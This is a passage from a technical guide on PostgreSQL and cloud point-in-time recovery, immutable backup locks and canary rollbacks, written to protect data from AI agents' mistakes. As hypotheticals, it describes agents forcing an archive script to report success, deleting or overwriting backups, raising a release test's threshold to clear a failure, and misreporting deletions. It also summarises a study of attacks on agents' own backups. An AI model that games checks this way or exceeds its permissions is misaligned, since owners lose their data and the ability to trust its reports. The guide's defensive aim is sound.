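The achievable RPO depends on how soon each log segment reaches the archive. PostgreSQL normally archives a 16 MB segment only when it is full. If each write adds 10 KB to the log, the retailer fills a segment every 80 seconds. The bicycle shop, with 30 orders an hour and no other writes, would take more than two days to fill one. Setting *archive_timeout* to 60 makes PostgreSQL start a new segment after a minute if there has been any activity. These segments still take up the full 16 MB, so the archive could grow by up to 23 GB a day, although the owner can compress them.

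This delay has little effect on recovery from a mistaken UPDATE, because the server still exists and its latest segments are either in the archive or on its disk. But if an agent deletes the whole server, the retailer would lose any writes that hadn't reached the archive, about 1,200 if the last minute is missing.

The restore time depends on the size of the copy and the amount of log to replay:

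restore time = copy size / copy speed + log size / replay speed

Copying 500 GB at 200 MB/s takes about 42 minutes. The log from 02:00 to 14:07:31 is about 8.7 GB. If PostgreSQL replays it at 20 MB/s, that adds about 7 minutes, so the restore takes about 49 minutes. If the retailer decides at 15:15 to restore, the copy will be ready for checking at about 16:04.

With weekly base backups, the retailer might have to replay almost seven days of log. That is about 121 GB, which would take an hour and 41 minutes on top of the copying. The owner should measure the replay speed rather than assume it, since it depends on the hardware and the changes being replayed.

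PostgreSQL also can't use a base backup to restore to a moment when that backup was still running. If the nightly backup runs from 02:00 to 02:42 and an agent makes a mistake at 02:20, the retailer has to start from the previous night's backup and replay a whole day of log.

Since version 17, PostgreSQL has also been able to make incremental backups, which contain only what has changed since an earlier backup. These save space, but each one is useless without the earlier backups it builds on, and PostgreSQL doesn't keep track of which backups are still needed. An agent asked to remove old backups could therefore delete Sunday's full backup and make all the incremental backups since then unusable.

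### How the managed services differ

Cloud providers can do the copying and archiving for the customer. Their services differ mainly in how far back a customer can restore, how recent the latest restorable moment is, and where the restored data ends up.

| Service | How far back | Latest restorable moment | Where the restored data goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS RDS | Up to 35 days | Usually within the last 5 minutes | New instance |
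| Google Cloud SQL, Enterprise | Up to 7 days | Usually within the last 5 minutes | New instance |
| Google Cloud SQL, Enterprise Plus | 14 days by default, up to 35 | Usually within the last 5 minutes | New instance |
| Azure SQL Database | 7 days by default, up to 35 (7 on the Basic tier) | About 10 minutes ago | New database on the same server |
| Supabase with its PITR add-on | 7, 14 or 28 days | Within 2 minutes of the last change | Same project or a new one |
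| Neon, free plan | 6 hours | Any moment in the window | Same database |
| Neon, paid plans | 1 day by default, up to 7 or 30 depending on the plan | Any moment in the window | Same database |

On RDS, AWS uploads the log every five minutes. AWS's *Restoring a DB instance to a specified time for Amazon RDS* explains that the *LatestRestorableTime* field shows how recent a restoration can be. A restoration always creates a new instance and leaves the old one unchanged. But according to AWS's *RestoreDBInstanceToPointInTime*, the new instance gets the default security group, which controls network access, and the default database settings. The retailer's website may be unable to connect to it. It is safer to name the right groups in the command:

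```bash
aws rds restore-db-instance-to-point-in-time \
    --source-db-instance-identifier retail-prod \
    --target-db-instance-identifier retail-restored \
    --restore-time 2026-11-10T14:07:31Z \
    --vpc-security-group-ids "$PROD_SECURITY_GROUP" \
    --db-parameter-group-name retail-settings
```

The new instance also usually runs in a single availability zone, even if the original had a standby in another. A comparison by Neon, which hosts PostgreSQL databases, gives the same 35-day limit for Aurora and lists restoration to a new instance.

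Cloud SQL also creates a new instance for PITR, but it can restore an ordinary backup over an existing instance as well. Google Cloud's *Restore an instance overview* warns that this deletes the logs that PITR needs. If an agent noticed that it had overwritten the addresses and restored last night's backup in place, it would remove the day's valid changes from the live database and delete the logs that could have recovered them. An agent should therefore not have permission to restore over a production instance.

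Azure SQL Database makes a full backup every week, a differential backup (everything changed since the last full one) every 12 or 24 hours, and a log backup about every 10 minutes. With the differential backups, a restore never has to replay a whole week of log. Customers can't turn these backups off, so an agent can't create a database without them. But in most service tiers, a new database can't be restored until its first full backup and the following log backup are complete. The full backup usually finishes within 30 minutes but can take longer for a large database. If an agent loads data into a new database and corrupts it before both backups finish, there may be nothing to restore.

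Supabase's *Database Backups* describes a restoration that replaces the data in the existing project, which is unavailable until the restoration finishes. For the retailer, this would discard the 51,000 later writes. Supabase can also restore to a new project, which leaves the existing data in place. The copy includes any scheduled jobs in the database, so another version of *Database Backups* advises users to disable extensions that act on outside systems. Otherwise the copy might, for example, send customers the same reminder again.

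### Whether the backups survive deletion of the database

PITR can't undo a control-plane deletion if the backups are deleted with the database. On RDS, whether they are depends on the delete call. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* says that the caller can keep the automated backups until the end of their retention period. The caller can also request a final snapshot, which doesn't expire.

AWS's descriptions of what happens without such a choice conflict. An article on AWS's support site states that RDS keeps the automated backups after a deletion. But Hannes, in *AWS RDS aurora cluster / instance*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, cites AWS's API documentation for the opposite default, which is to remove them immediately. Grigorev's experience fits the second version, because AWS told him that his deletion request had also removed the snapshots. An owner should assume that the backups will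 go unless the call explicitly keeps them:

```bash
aws rds delete-db-instance \
    --db-instance-identifier retail-old \
    --final-db-snapshot-identifier retail-old-final \
    --no-delete-automated-backups
```

The weakness is that whoever deletes the database also decides what happens to its backups. An agent that has mistaken production for staging has no reason to keep them, since staging data is usually easy to replace. A team could give the agent a deletion script that always includes these two options, but the agent could still call AWS directly.

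On Cloud SQL, the owner can restore a deleted instance to a chosen moment if PITR and retained backups were both already on when it was deleted. The logs and automated backups then expire gradually. With a 14-day retention setting, the last log expires 14 days after the deletion. The owner can also have Cloud SQL take a final backup at every deletion, which is kept for 30 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL backups overview*.

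Azure takes a last log backup before it deletes a database, so the owner can restore the database right up to the deletion, as long as its server still exists. If an agent deletes the server, its databases and their PITR backups are deleted too, and only the separate long-term backups survive, if the owner has set them up. On Supabase, deleting a project permanently removes its backups as well.

| Service | After someone deletes the database | After someone deletes what contains it |
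|---|---|---|
| AWS RDS | Automated backups survive if the delete call keeps them; a final snapshot has no expiry date | Not applicable |
| Google Cloud SQL | PITR works if it and retained backups were on | Deleting the project also deletes on-demand backups of the standard type |
| Azure SQL Database | PITR works until the retention period ends | Deleting the server leaves only long-term backups |
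| Supabase | PITR can restore a dropped table or schema | Deleting the project destroys all its backups |

The same credentials usually give access even to the backups that survive. According to AWS's *Deleting retained automated backups*, a single command deletes a retained backup. An agent looking for unused resources could easily find one, because it costs money and no longer belongs to a running database. Protecting against this requires a copy in a separate account.

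### Branches and rewinding in place

Copying 500 GB takes most of the retailer's restore time. Some services avoid the copy by keeping the change history in the storage system. Neon keeps the log records there for a set period and uses them to reconstruct the database as it was at any moment the user chooses within that period.

This makes it possible to create a branch, a second database that starts from a past state of the first. The branch is copy-on-write, so both databases share the same stored data until one of them changes something, and only the changed parts take up extra space. If the retailer creates a branch as of 14:07:31 and changes 1 GB of data in it, the branch needs roughly 1 GB of extra storage rather than another 500 GB.

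The retailer can then read the old addresses from the branch while the production database continues to take orders. Neon's *Branch reset and restore* also describes how to query the database as it was at a past moment, so the administrator can check several possible times before creating the branch. On PostgreSQL without this kind of storage, each wrong guess about the time might take another 49 minutes. Databricks, a data platform company, offers the same kind of branching in its Lakebase database, with a window of up to 30 days.

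Branches are also useful before a mistake. An agent can run an UPDATE on a branch first, and a person or a script can count how many rows changed. If the count is 2 million instead of one, the team deletes the branch, and production is unaffected. This works only if the agent's credentials give it access only to the branch. The branch contains real customer data, so using one doesn't protect against disclosure.

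The other fast method is to rewind the production database itself. Neon does this in a few seconds, and the connection string stays the same, so the retailer doesn't have to point its website at a new server. Neon notes that existing connections break during the restore and that only root branches, those without a parent, can be rewound. Rewinding the retailer's database would also remove the 51,000 later writes. Rewinding is a good choice when the whole database is useless, for example after an agent has dropped every table, or when somebody notices the mistake within seconds. In other cases a separate branch is safer.

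Both methods depend on the history window. Neon's *History window* gives a limit of six hours or 1 GB of changes on the free plan. If an agent makes a mistake at 23:00 and nobody notices until 08:00, the database can no longer be restored to its state before the mistake. Paid plans allow 7 or 30 days, but new projects start with a window of one day, so a mistake on Friday evening would be too old to undo by Monday unless the owner had extended the window.

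A longer window is not very expensive. The retailer adds about 17 GB to its log each day, and Neon charges $0.20 per GB a month for history, so seven days would cost about $24 a month and 30 days about $104. The larger problem is that the branches and the history are in the same project as the production database. An agent with access to the project's settings can set the window to zero, which turns off restoration.

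Azure's Hyperscale tier shortens the copying in a similar way. It uses storage snapshots to back up and restore databases, so it can restore even a large one quickly.

### Why a restoration can fail

Point-in-time recovery may never have been turned on. In Cloud SQL's Enterprise edition, it is on by default for instances created in the web console, but off for those created through the command line, Terraform or the API, which an agent would normally use. Supabase sells it as an add-on, listed at $100 a month for a 7-day recovery window, $200 for 14 days and $400 for 28. A small project may reasonably decide not to buy it.

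Some services popular with people who build software with agents have only daily copies. Replit (2026) announced daily backups of production databases in September, which users must turn on by choosing a retention period. Prisma keeps daily snapshots for its hosted PostgreSQL service and planned to add PITR in November 2026. With a daily copy, the retailer could still recover most of the addresses, but not those that customers had changed since it was made.

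An owner can check the setting in a minute:

```bash
aws rds describe-db-instances \
    --query 'DBInstances[*].[DBInstanceIdentifier,BackupRetentionPeriod,LatestRestorableTime]' \
    --output table

gcloud sql instances describe retail-prod \
    --format='value(settings.backupConfiguration.pointInTimeRecoveryEnabled)'
```

On RDS, a retention period of zero means that automated backups are off.

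Recovery can also fail if the log has a gap. PostgreSQL has to replay the segments in order, so it can't skip a missing one. If a segment from 10:00 is missing, the retailer can restore its database to about 10:00 but not to 14:07:31. When the log ends before the target, PostgreSQL shuts down with an error. If a segment is corrupt, the administrator has to start the recovery over with a target before the damage.

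Gaps in the archive can go unnoticed. PostgreSQL treats a segment as safely archived if the archive command returns exit code zero, and then reuses the file. Suppose an agent has to fix an archive script that keeps reporting errors, and it makes the script always return zero. The errors stop, but any segment the script fails to copy is lost.

If the command correctly reports its failures, PostgreSQL keeps the segments and tries again. The segments then accumulate on the server's disk, and if the disk fills up, the database shuts down until somebody frees some space. The *pg_stat_archiver* view counts failures but misses some, such as "command not found" errors. An alert should therefore go off when the newest archived segment is too old, rather than when the failure count rises.

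People also create gaps in recovery coverage while fixing something else. In *Point-in-time recovery failing (archive_command)*, a Cloud SQL user describes archiving errors on an instance labelled as production. The user stopped the errors by turning PITR off and restarting the instance, and planned to turn PITR on again. Google Cloud's documentation says turning PITR off deletes the existing logs, so the user could no longer have restored the database to any moment before PITR came back on. The user later reported solving the problem by shortening the log retention period, which also reduces how far back a restoration can go. An agent could arrive at either fix by the same trial and error.

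A database's logs can have gaps even when archiving works. On RDS for SQL Server, changing the recovery model, which controls how much the database logs, can break the log sequence, and AWS doesn't always detect this. In PostgreSQL, the log omits the contents of tables created as UNLOGGED, an option that makes writing faster, and Google Cloud warns that these tables are empty after a restoration. An agent asked to speed up an import might make either change without realising that it affects recovery.

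The damage can also be older than the recovery window. *Recovering Cloud SQL Database Deleted 9 Days Ago with 7-Day Backup Retention (2025)* is a request for help, posted on Google's forum by a user who had deleted a PostgreSQL instance. By Google's rules, the last automated backup would have expired two days before the post. As with soft delete, the window has to be longer than the time it takes to detect the mistake and decide what to do about it. Monthly copies are a useful addition for data that people rarely look at, though each can only restore the state on the day it was made.

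Finally, a restored database can be slow at first. RDS can list a restored instance as available before all its data is on the new disk. AWS loads the rest from its file storage in the background, and a query that needs missing data has to wait for it. A page that normally loads in under a second may take many seconds, and the website may time out. Administrators can reduce these delays by reading the most important tables from start to finish before they let customers in. At 200 MB/s, reading all 500 GB would take another 42 minutes, so the retailer should start with customers, products and recent orders, and include the reading time in its RTO.

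AWS's *Why does the point-in-time restore of my Amazon RDS DB instance take...* adds that RDS starts from the snapshot closest to the target and then applies the log. Restoration therefore takes longer the later the mistake occurs after the nightly snapshot, because there is more log to apply, up to almost a full day of it. An owner who times a restoration to set an RTO should choose a target shortly before the next snapshot.

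## Backups that the agent's credentials cannot delete

An agent that deletes an RDS database can often delete the retained backup too, because both calls use the same credentials. If permission restrictions fail, recovery works only if it doesn't depend on those same permissions. A business using such an agent therefore needs at least one backup that the agent can't delete with any credential it can get.

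### What the evidence supports

Jarmak would give the agent no credential that can delete, rewrite or replace a backup, or shorten its retention. The agent may still see when the last backup succeeded and whether restore tests passed. Separate administrators should hold the authority to change backup policy or remove copies, and the agent should not have that authority even when someone has approved temporary extra rights for it.

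Jarmak grades the direct support for this safeguard as two practitioner anecdotes, which show that the failure can happen but not how often. One appears to describe the PocketOS case and reports that the backups could not be recovered, but Railway later restored the data, which makes the anecdote weaker evidence. Operators can still check whether their own agent's credentials can delete the backups without knowing how often such failures occur. If the credentials can, Jarmak recommends separating that authority from the agent before working on prompts or filters.

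*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on files that an agent keeps for itself, such as its memory and instructions. The researchers copied the files, made one legitimate change, corrupted the files, then tried to restore them. The backup belonged either to the agent's own operating-system account or to a separate, protected one. In half the cases, the attack also destroyed every backup the agent could reach.

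| Where the backup was | Files corrupted | Files corrupted and reachable backups destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Restored | Not restored |
| Protected account | Restored | Restored |

In a further test of eight attacks, the protected backup restored the exact original files every time. This result follows almost directly from the setup, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often backups survive. The researchers also knew which copy was good, and every successful restoration in the table discarded the legitimate change. The protected and exposed backups worked equally well against ordinary corruption, so a team that tests recovery only by damaging its data would see no difference between them.

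### Two copies and one credential

Suppose the shop keeps two backups, and each is unusable 5% of the time for reasons of its own, such as a failed job or a damaged file. If those failures are independent, the shop loses both copies in one incident out of 400:

5% × 5% = 0.25%

Now suppose that in 2% of incidents the agent also has a credential that reaches both copies, and deletes them. In the other 98%, the copies still fail independently:

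2% + (98% × 0.25%) = 2.245%, or about 2.2%

The shop is now about nine times as likely to lose both. A third copy under the same credential would hardly help, because the total would fall only to about 2.0%. It is much more effective to take the credential away from one of the two copies. In the 2% of incidents where the agent deletes the copy it can still reach, the shop then loses everything only if the protected copy is also unusable:

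(2% × 5%) + (98% × 0.25%) = 0.345%

These percentages are assumptions, and few operators could estimate their own. But even if the shared credential led to the loss of both copies in only one incident out of 400, it would double the risk of losing both.

Separate credentials also don't make two copies fully independent. Both may come from the same faulty export script, or contain the same wrong prices.

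### Another account, another administrator, another provider

The shop can put more or less distance between production and its backups, and each step removes one way of losing both together.

| Where the second copy is | What could still destroy both, or cut off access to them |
|---|---|
| Same cloud account, separate role | An account-wide credential, or closure of the account |
| Another account in the same organization | Whoever administers the whole organization |
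| Another organization with other administrators | A mistake by the cloud provider |
| Another provider | A laptop or password store that holds both logins |

For recovery from ransomware and other destructive events, AWS recommends that the recovery environment share no identities, encryption keys or network paths with production. It describes three accounts: a production account that runs the service, a recovery account that controls the backups, and an isolated account where the team restores and checks them.

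The separation fails if the same process can log in to both accounts. At a small company, one developer probably administers everything, and her laptop may store the logins for both accounts in one configuration file, which an agent running on that laptop can read. She could keep the backup account's login off the laptop and protect it with a physical security key, so that no program can log in without her.

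The way copies get into the second account matters too. If a nightly job in production uploads them, its credential should only be able to add files:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:PutObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-backups/*"
}
```

With versioning on, uploading an empty file under an old name adds a new version and keeps the earlier one. Alternatively, the backup account can fetch the copies itself, so that production needs no credential for the backups. The backup account then needs a credential that can read all of the shop's customer data.

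Keeping a copy with another provider also protects against the first provider's mistakes. UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with 615,000 members, had replicated its data across two Google Cloud regions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that Google accidentally deleted the fund's subscription, which removed the data in both regions. UniSuper recovered because it had a backup with a different provider.

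No AI agent was involved, but the failure had the same structure as a deletion with an account-wide token. Using two regions protects against a fire or power cut in one of them, but here a single action on the subscription they shared affected both.

The outside copy saved UniSuper's data, but members could not access their accounts from 29 April until 15 May. An operator who relies on such a copy needs somewhere to restore it, and should set a recovery time objective (RTO) that allows for the time a restore takes.

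A provider can also cut off access without deleting anything. The Pragmatic Engineer reports that in May 2026 Google Cloud blocked the hosting company Railway's account, which took Railway offline. Many hosting companies, like Railway, rent infrastructure from a larger company, so a customer who wants two independent providers should ask each where it stores the data.

### Locks on individual files

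Separation limits who has permission to delete a copy. If the backup is also immutable, nobody, not even an administrator of the backup account, can alter or delete it until a set date.

S3's version of this is Object Lock, which protects individual file versions. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* describes two modes. In governance mode, a caller with a special permission can override the lock by asking to do so. In compliance mode, nobody can delete the version or shorten its retention period, not even the account's root user, who otherwise has unlimited rights.

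```bash
aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-backups --key orders.dump \
    --version-id "$VERSION"
# AWS refuses in both modes

aws s3api delete-object --bucket shop-backups --key orders.dump \
    --version-id "$VERSION" --bypass-governance-retention
# governance mode: succeeds if the caller has the bypass permission
# compliance mode: AWS still refuses
```

On the command line, the caller has to add the override explicitly, but the S3 web console adds it to every request by default. An administrator who has the permission can therefore delete a locked backup there without noticing the lock. An agent that controls a browser with the administrator's login could do the same.

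A delete call that doesn't name a version still adds a delete marker to a locked file, so an agent may report that it has deleted a backup that still exists. A person looking for the backup during an incident may also conclude that it is gone.

Object Lock also offers a legal hold, which has no end date. Anyone with the relevant permission can remove it, so it is weaker than compliance mode against an agent with broad permissions.

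Other storage services advertise S3 compatibility, but their locks can be weaker. Storj's *Object Lock* says the account owner and any user with default project access can override governance mode. VAST Data supports only governance mode. Anyone who moves backups to such a service should check which lock modes it supports and who can override them.

### Locks on whole vaults

AWS Backup backs up many AWS services and stores the backups in containers called vaults. Its Vault Lock has the same two modes as Object Lock. AWS warns that a single permission, *DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration*, is enough to remove a governance lock at any time.

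A compliance lock starts with a grace time of at least three days, during which an administrator can still change or remove it. After that, neither the customer nor AWS can remove the lock while the vault contains backups. One parameter decides which mode the owner gets:

```bash
aws backup put-backup-vault-lock-configuration \
    --backup-vault-name shop-vault \
    --min-retention-days 7 \
    --max-retention-days 35 \
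    --changeable-for-days 3
```

If an agent writes the shop's setup script and leaves out the command's last line, the command creates the weaker governance lock and reports no error. The owner should check both that the vault's *Locked* field is true and that *LockDate*, the end of the grace time, has passed, because AWS shows *Locked* as true even during the grace time.

A logically air-gapped vault is a stricter kind of vault that uses accounts and permissions to separate backups, whereas an air gap usually means that no network connects the backup to anything else. According to AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault*, AWS stores the backups in an account that it owns, the vault is always in compliance mode, and the minimum retention is seven days. In AWS's sample output, the lock takes effect when the vault is created, so there seems to be no grace time.

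| Protection | Who can delete a copy before it expires | What happens if someone closes the account |
|---|---|---|
| S3 Object Lock, governance | Anyone with the bypass permission | The copy goes with the account |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance | Nobody | The copy goes with the account |
| S3 legal hold | Anyone with permission to remove the hold and delete the file | The copy goes with the account |
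| Vault Lock, governance | Anyone with permission to remove the lock and delete backups | AWS deletes the copy after 90 days |
| Vault Lock, compliance, after the grace time | Nobody | AWS deletes the copy after 90 days |
| Logically air-gapped vault | Nobody | Access ends after the post-closure period |

Even the strongest locks don't protect backups if the account is closed, although with AWS Backup the owner has 90 days to reopen the account. An agent should never hold a credential that can close an account, and warnings about a closure should go to more than one person.

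Azure and Google Cloud have similar features. On Azure, an administrator can make a backup vault immutable and then lock that setting, after which nobody can turn immutability off. Until it is locked, an administrator can turn it off, much as in AWS's governance mode. Azure Blob Storage has a comparable retention policy for files. On Google Cloud, the owner of a storage bucket can set a minimum retention period and lock it. Nobody can then shorten the period or delete a file before it reaches that age, and Google also places a lien on the project to prevent its deletion. Google's backup service also has vaults with an enforced minimum retention period.

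### Approval by several people

A lock keeps a backup from being deleted, but the owner can still lose access to it. AWS points out that this happens if somebody takes over the root login of the backup account or of the whole organization.

In June 2025, AWS (2025) added multi-party approval to its air-gapped vaults for this situation. AWS's *Multi-party approval for logically air-gapped vaults* describes the steps:

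1. Before any incident, an administrator sets up a second organization for recovery and names a team of approvers there.
2. The administrator links the team to the vault. Unlinking it later requires the team's consent.
3. When the main account is out of reach, a recovery account requests access to the vault.
4. AWS emails the approvers, and the request succeeds once enough of them agree.
5. The recovery account gets a view of the vault from which it can restore backups but not change or delete them.

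The approval only gives access to the backups, and no number of approvers can delete a copy before its expiry date. Azure can instead require an administrator to get a second person's permission before weakening a backup vault's protection, for example by turning off soft delete. This suits a company that doesn't want permanent locks, but it depends on the second person reading the request, which is the weak point of approvals in general.

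AWS stores the approval teams only in its Northern Virginia region, so a company that restores in Frankfurt still depends on Northern Virginia. For the bicycle shop, a second organization with a team of approvers is probably too much. A separate backup account with a compliance lock and a physical security key gives the shop most of the benefit.

### Losing a backup without deleting it

An agent can leave the shop with no usable backup even if it never makes a delete call. Most of the ways it could do this look like ordinary maintenance.

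An agent can accidentally drop a database from the backup schedule. Suppose it moves the orders database to a new server and forgets the tag that the schedule uses to select databases. No backup job runs for the database after that, so no failure is reported. With seven days' retention, the last copy expires a week later, and a compliance lock doesn't prevent this because it only protects copies that exist. The shop needs an alarm that goes off when the newest protected copy is more than, say, 26 hours old. AWS Backup can also run scheduled checks that a given resource has a copy in an air-gapped vault.

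An agent trying to reduce the storage bill might cut retention from 30 days to three. If the vault's lock sets a minimum of seven days, AWS rejects new backup jobs with the shorter retention. The old copies are safe, but the shop has no new ones until somebody notices, so failed jobs need an alarm. The minimum doesn't apply to backups that were already in the vault when it was locked.

In S3, an upload that specifies its own retention period overrides the bucket's default, so a script could store each backup with a one-day lock in a bucket whose default is 30 days. The owner can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period in the bucket's policy, or by not giving the uploading account permission to set retention. For vault locks, AWS's *How to enforce Minimum and Maximum Retention Periods* describes a similar limit for all accounts in an organization.

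A locked backup can't be restored if an agent deletes its encryption key and nobody cancels the deletion during the waiting period. AWS avoids this in air-gapped vaults by encrypting the copies with its own key, which the customer can't delete. If the customer supplies a key instead, AWS advises keeping it in a different account.

Encryption can also stop copies from reaching the vault. AWS's *Primary backups to logically air-gapped vaults* warns that AWS can't copy some resources there if they are encrypted with one of its default keys. When a copy fails, AWS keeps the backup in the ordinary vault, where the shop's agent may be able to delete it.

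To copy a server's image into an air-gapped vault, AWS briefly shares the image with one of its own accounts. The copy fails if a company has a rule that automatically revokes sharing with outside accounts, as some do. An agent asked to tighten security could easily write such a rule. Somebody can also disable an image in a locked vault, which blocks restoration until the image is re-enabled.

A lock also protects corrupted backups, and the good ones can expire before anyone notices the mistake. AWS therefore advises keeping backups for longer than a mistake could realistically go unnoticed. The shop could keep 14 daily backups and 12 monthly ones, since someone would probably notice wrong prices within two weeks and an error in old invoices within a year.

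Keeping a fixed number of backups is riskier than keeping every backup for a fixed time. Suppose a script makes a new backup each time it runs, keeps the seven newest and deletes the rest. An agent damages the orders table and then, while repairing the script, runs it seven times in an hour. All seven remaining backups now contain the damage. If the script kept every backup for seven days, or if each backup were locked for seven days, the good ones would still be there.

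Once somebody discovers the damage, an administrator should put a legal hold on the last good copy so that it can't expire while the team investigates.

The shop can deny its agent many of these calls. AWS's *backup-recovery-point-manual-deletion-disabled*, an automated check, looks for a vault policy that denies the first three actions below. The others cover the remaining routes, including deletion of the policy itself:

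```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": [
    "backup:DeleteRecoveryPoint",
    "backup:UpdateRecoveryPointLifecycle",
    "backup:PutBackupVaultAccessPolicy",
    "backup:DeleteBackupVaultAccessPolicy",
    "backup:DeleteBackupVaultLockConfiguration",
    "backup:UpdateBackupPlan",
    "backup:DeleteBackupPlan",
    "backup:DeleteBackupSelection",
    "kms:DisableKey",
    "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
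    "ec2:DisableImage"
  ],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

This list doesn't stop the agent from removing a tag, and it applies only to the identity it is attached to. The alarm for old copies is the better safeguard, because it goes off whatever the cause. It should run in the backup account, where the agent can't switch it off.

None of these measures keeps the data confidential. According to AWS, Vault Lock doesn't prevent someone from sharing a disk snapshot with another account through EC2, so the owner has to deny that API call separately.

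### What the extra copies cost

A locked copy costs money until it expires. At an assumed price of five cents per GB a month, with each copy kept for 35 days, even daily full copies of the bicycle shop's 2 GB database take up only 70 GB and cost $3.50 a month. The larger retailer has 500 GB, so daily full copies take up 17,500 GB and cost $875 a month. If its backup service stores one full copy and then only the 10 GB that change each day, the total is 840 GB, which costs $42 a month.

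The objection is therefore weak for a small database. For a large one, its strength depends on whether the copies in the protected location are full or incremental, which the owner should check before choosing a retention period. If they are full, the retailer could lock one copy a week and keep the daily ones in ordinary storage. Five locked copies cost $125 a month, but the retailer could lose up to a week of orders if an agent destroyed everything else.

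AWS charges nothing extra for Vault Lock or multi-party approval. Customers who have set up approval can also send backups straight to an air-gapped vault and pay for one copy instead of two. That copy is well protected against an agent, but AWS still recommends keeping another copy in a different region.

### Mistakes that nobody can delete

Immutability also protects data that was stored by mistake. Suppose an agent exports 5,000 GB of server logs to the wrong bucket, and the bucket locks every new file in compliance mode for a year. Nobody can delete the logs during that year, and at five cents per GB a month, the company will pay $3,000 to store them. A typing error can be worse, because entering 3650 days instead of 365 locks the backups for ten years. In AWS Backup, a backup with the retention setting "Always" in a vault with a compliance lock stays there forever and continues to incur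 storage charges.

Several precautions limit this risk:

- Set a maximum retention period as well as a minimum, so that AWS rejects a backup with a ten-year lifetime.
- Try the settings in governance mode first, and switch to compliance mode once they work.
- Use the grace time on a vault lock to check the first few backups.
- Give the agent no permission to create locks or choose retention periods.
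- Keep the locked backups in an account that contains nothing else.

The last of these also makes it possible to delete locked files early. On S3, the only way to delete a file in compliance mode before its retention period ends is to close the account. If the account holds only backups, the shop can close it without affecting production. Doing so deletes the good copies along with the mistake, so the shop should make new ones elsewhere first.

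Governance mode avoids most of these problems, and it may be enough if the agent and every identity it can assume lack the override permission. But the backup then depends on permissions again. Compliance mode is safer for the copy that has to survive even if the shop's permissions are wrong.

### Personal data that has to be erased

Immutable backups can conflict with privacy law. Under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can in many cases require a company to erase their personal data without undue delay, but nobody can remove one customer's data from a locked backup. The law also gives the shop a reason to keep backups, because Article 32 lists the ability to restore personal data after an incident among the security measures a company should take where appropriate. Article 17 doesn't specify how it applies to backups, so the shop should take legal advice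 before it settles on a retention period.

A common approach is to erase the customer's data from the live database at once, let the backups expire on schedule, and make sure that no restoration brings the data back. Suppose a customer asks the shop to erase her data on 1 June. The last backup that contains it dates from 31 May and has a 35-day lock, so it expires on 5 July. If the shop restores that backup on 20 June, her data is in the database again. To prevent this, the shop keeps a list of erased customers' numbers and deletes those customers' data again after every restoration, before it reopens. The list has to be stored outside the database, because otherwise the restoration would revert the list too.

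The conflict grows with the retention period. The shop wants to keep copies for a year in case somebody discovers an error late, but a year is a long time to keep the address of a customer who has asked to be forgotten. The shop could reduce the conflict by locking its invoices for a long time and the rest of its customer data for 35 days. Tax law often requires companies to keep invoices for years, and Article 17 makes an exception for data that the law requires a company to keep.

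Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and destroy the key when the customer asks for erasure. The locked copies remain, but nobody can read that customer's data in them. However, an agent or anyone else able to delete the keys could make every backup unreadable despite the lock. The keys would need their own backup with its own waiting period, and an erasure would be complete only when that copy had expired too. For a shop this size, using a 35-day lock and a list of erased customers is easier to run and has fewer ways to fail.

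## Automatic rollback of releases and of agents' changes

Restoring a locked backup can take hours. If an agent's mistake is a faulty software release rather than a deletion, the operator can usually return to the previous version within minutes, and a release system can do this automatically. To limit the damage before a rollback, many operators use progressive delivery, in which they release a change to a growing share of traffic and use measurements to decide whether to continue. The small share that receives the change first is called the canary.

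### A canary release, step by step

Take a web service that receives 2,000 requests a second, of which 0.1% normally fail. An agent writes a change with a fault that raises the failure rate to 2.0%, an increase of 1.9 percentage points. With progressive delivery, the release goes like this:

1. The release system starts a few servers with the new version and sends them 5% of the traffic, or 100 requests a second.
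2. It measures the canary's error rate and latency (how long requests take), and compares them with those of servers running the old version.
3. It waits several minutes, so that the canary handles enough requests for a meaningful comparison.
4. If the canary does about as well as the old version, the system raises its share to 25%, then 50%, then 100%, and measures again at each stage.
5. If the canary does worse, the system sends all traffic back to the old version.

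The cost of the fault depends on how much traffic it reaches and for how long:

extra failures = requests per second × share of traffic × added error rate × seconds

At full release, ten minutes of this fault costs 22,800 failed requests. With a 5% canary, it costs 1,140.

Argo Rollouts is an open-source release tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a group of servers. An operator writes the stages and the test into its configuration, roughly like this:

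```yaml
# Stages of the release
strategy:
  canary:
    steps:
      - setWeight: 5
      - analysis: {templates: [{templateName: error-rate}]}
      - setWeight: 25
      - analysis: {templates: [{templateName: error-rate}]}
      - setWeight: 50
      - analysis: {templates: [{templateName: error-rate}]}

# The "error-rate" test, without the query that fetches the number
metrics:
  - name: error-rate
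    interval: 1m
    count: 10
    failureLimit: 2
    successCondition: result[0] < 0.01
```

The test checks the canary's error rate ten times, a minute apart, and aborts the release on the third result of 1% or more. The agent's fault triggers this after about three minutes and 342 failed requests.

Argo Rollouts can divide traffic this finely only with a component that routes individual requests. Otherwise it adjusts the number of servers, so a service with ten servers can't have a canary smaller than 10%.

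After an abort, Argo Rollouts marks the release as degraded. The configuration still names the faulty version, so a person has to change it back. An agent asked to clear the degraded status might instead retry the release or raise the 1% limit, so the agent that writes a release shouldn't have permission to edit the release's tests. Rollback may also be impossible if an agent has deleted old program images to save storage.

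### Comparing the canary with a baseline

A fixed error-rate limit of 1% is easy to understand, but it can fail the canary for a problem the new version didn't cause. If a payment company has an outage, the error rate rises on both old and new servers. Comparing the two versions over the same minutes avoids this.

Kayenta, which Netflix and Google released as open source in 2018, makes this comparison statistically. Its developers recommend comparing the canary with a group of newly started servers of the same size that runs the old version. Servers that have been running for days have full caches and may be faster for that reason alone.

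For each measurement, such as errors or latency, Kayenta uses the Mann-Whitney U test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether the canary's tend to be higher or lower than the baseline's. Suppose each group has one error rate a minute for ten minutes, and all ten canary values are higher than all ten baseline values. If the versions were equally good, this would happen by chance once in 184,756 comparisons. After only three minutes, the same result would happen by chance once in 20, so even an obvious difference takes time to confirm.

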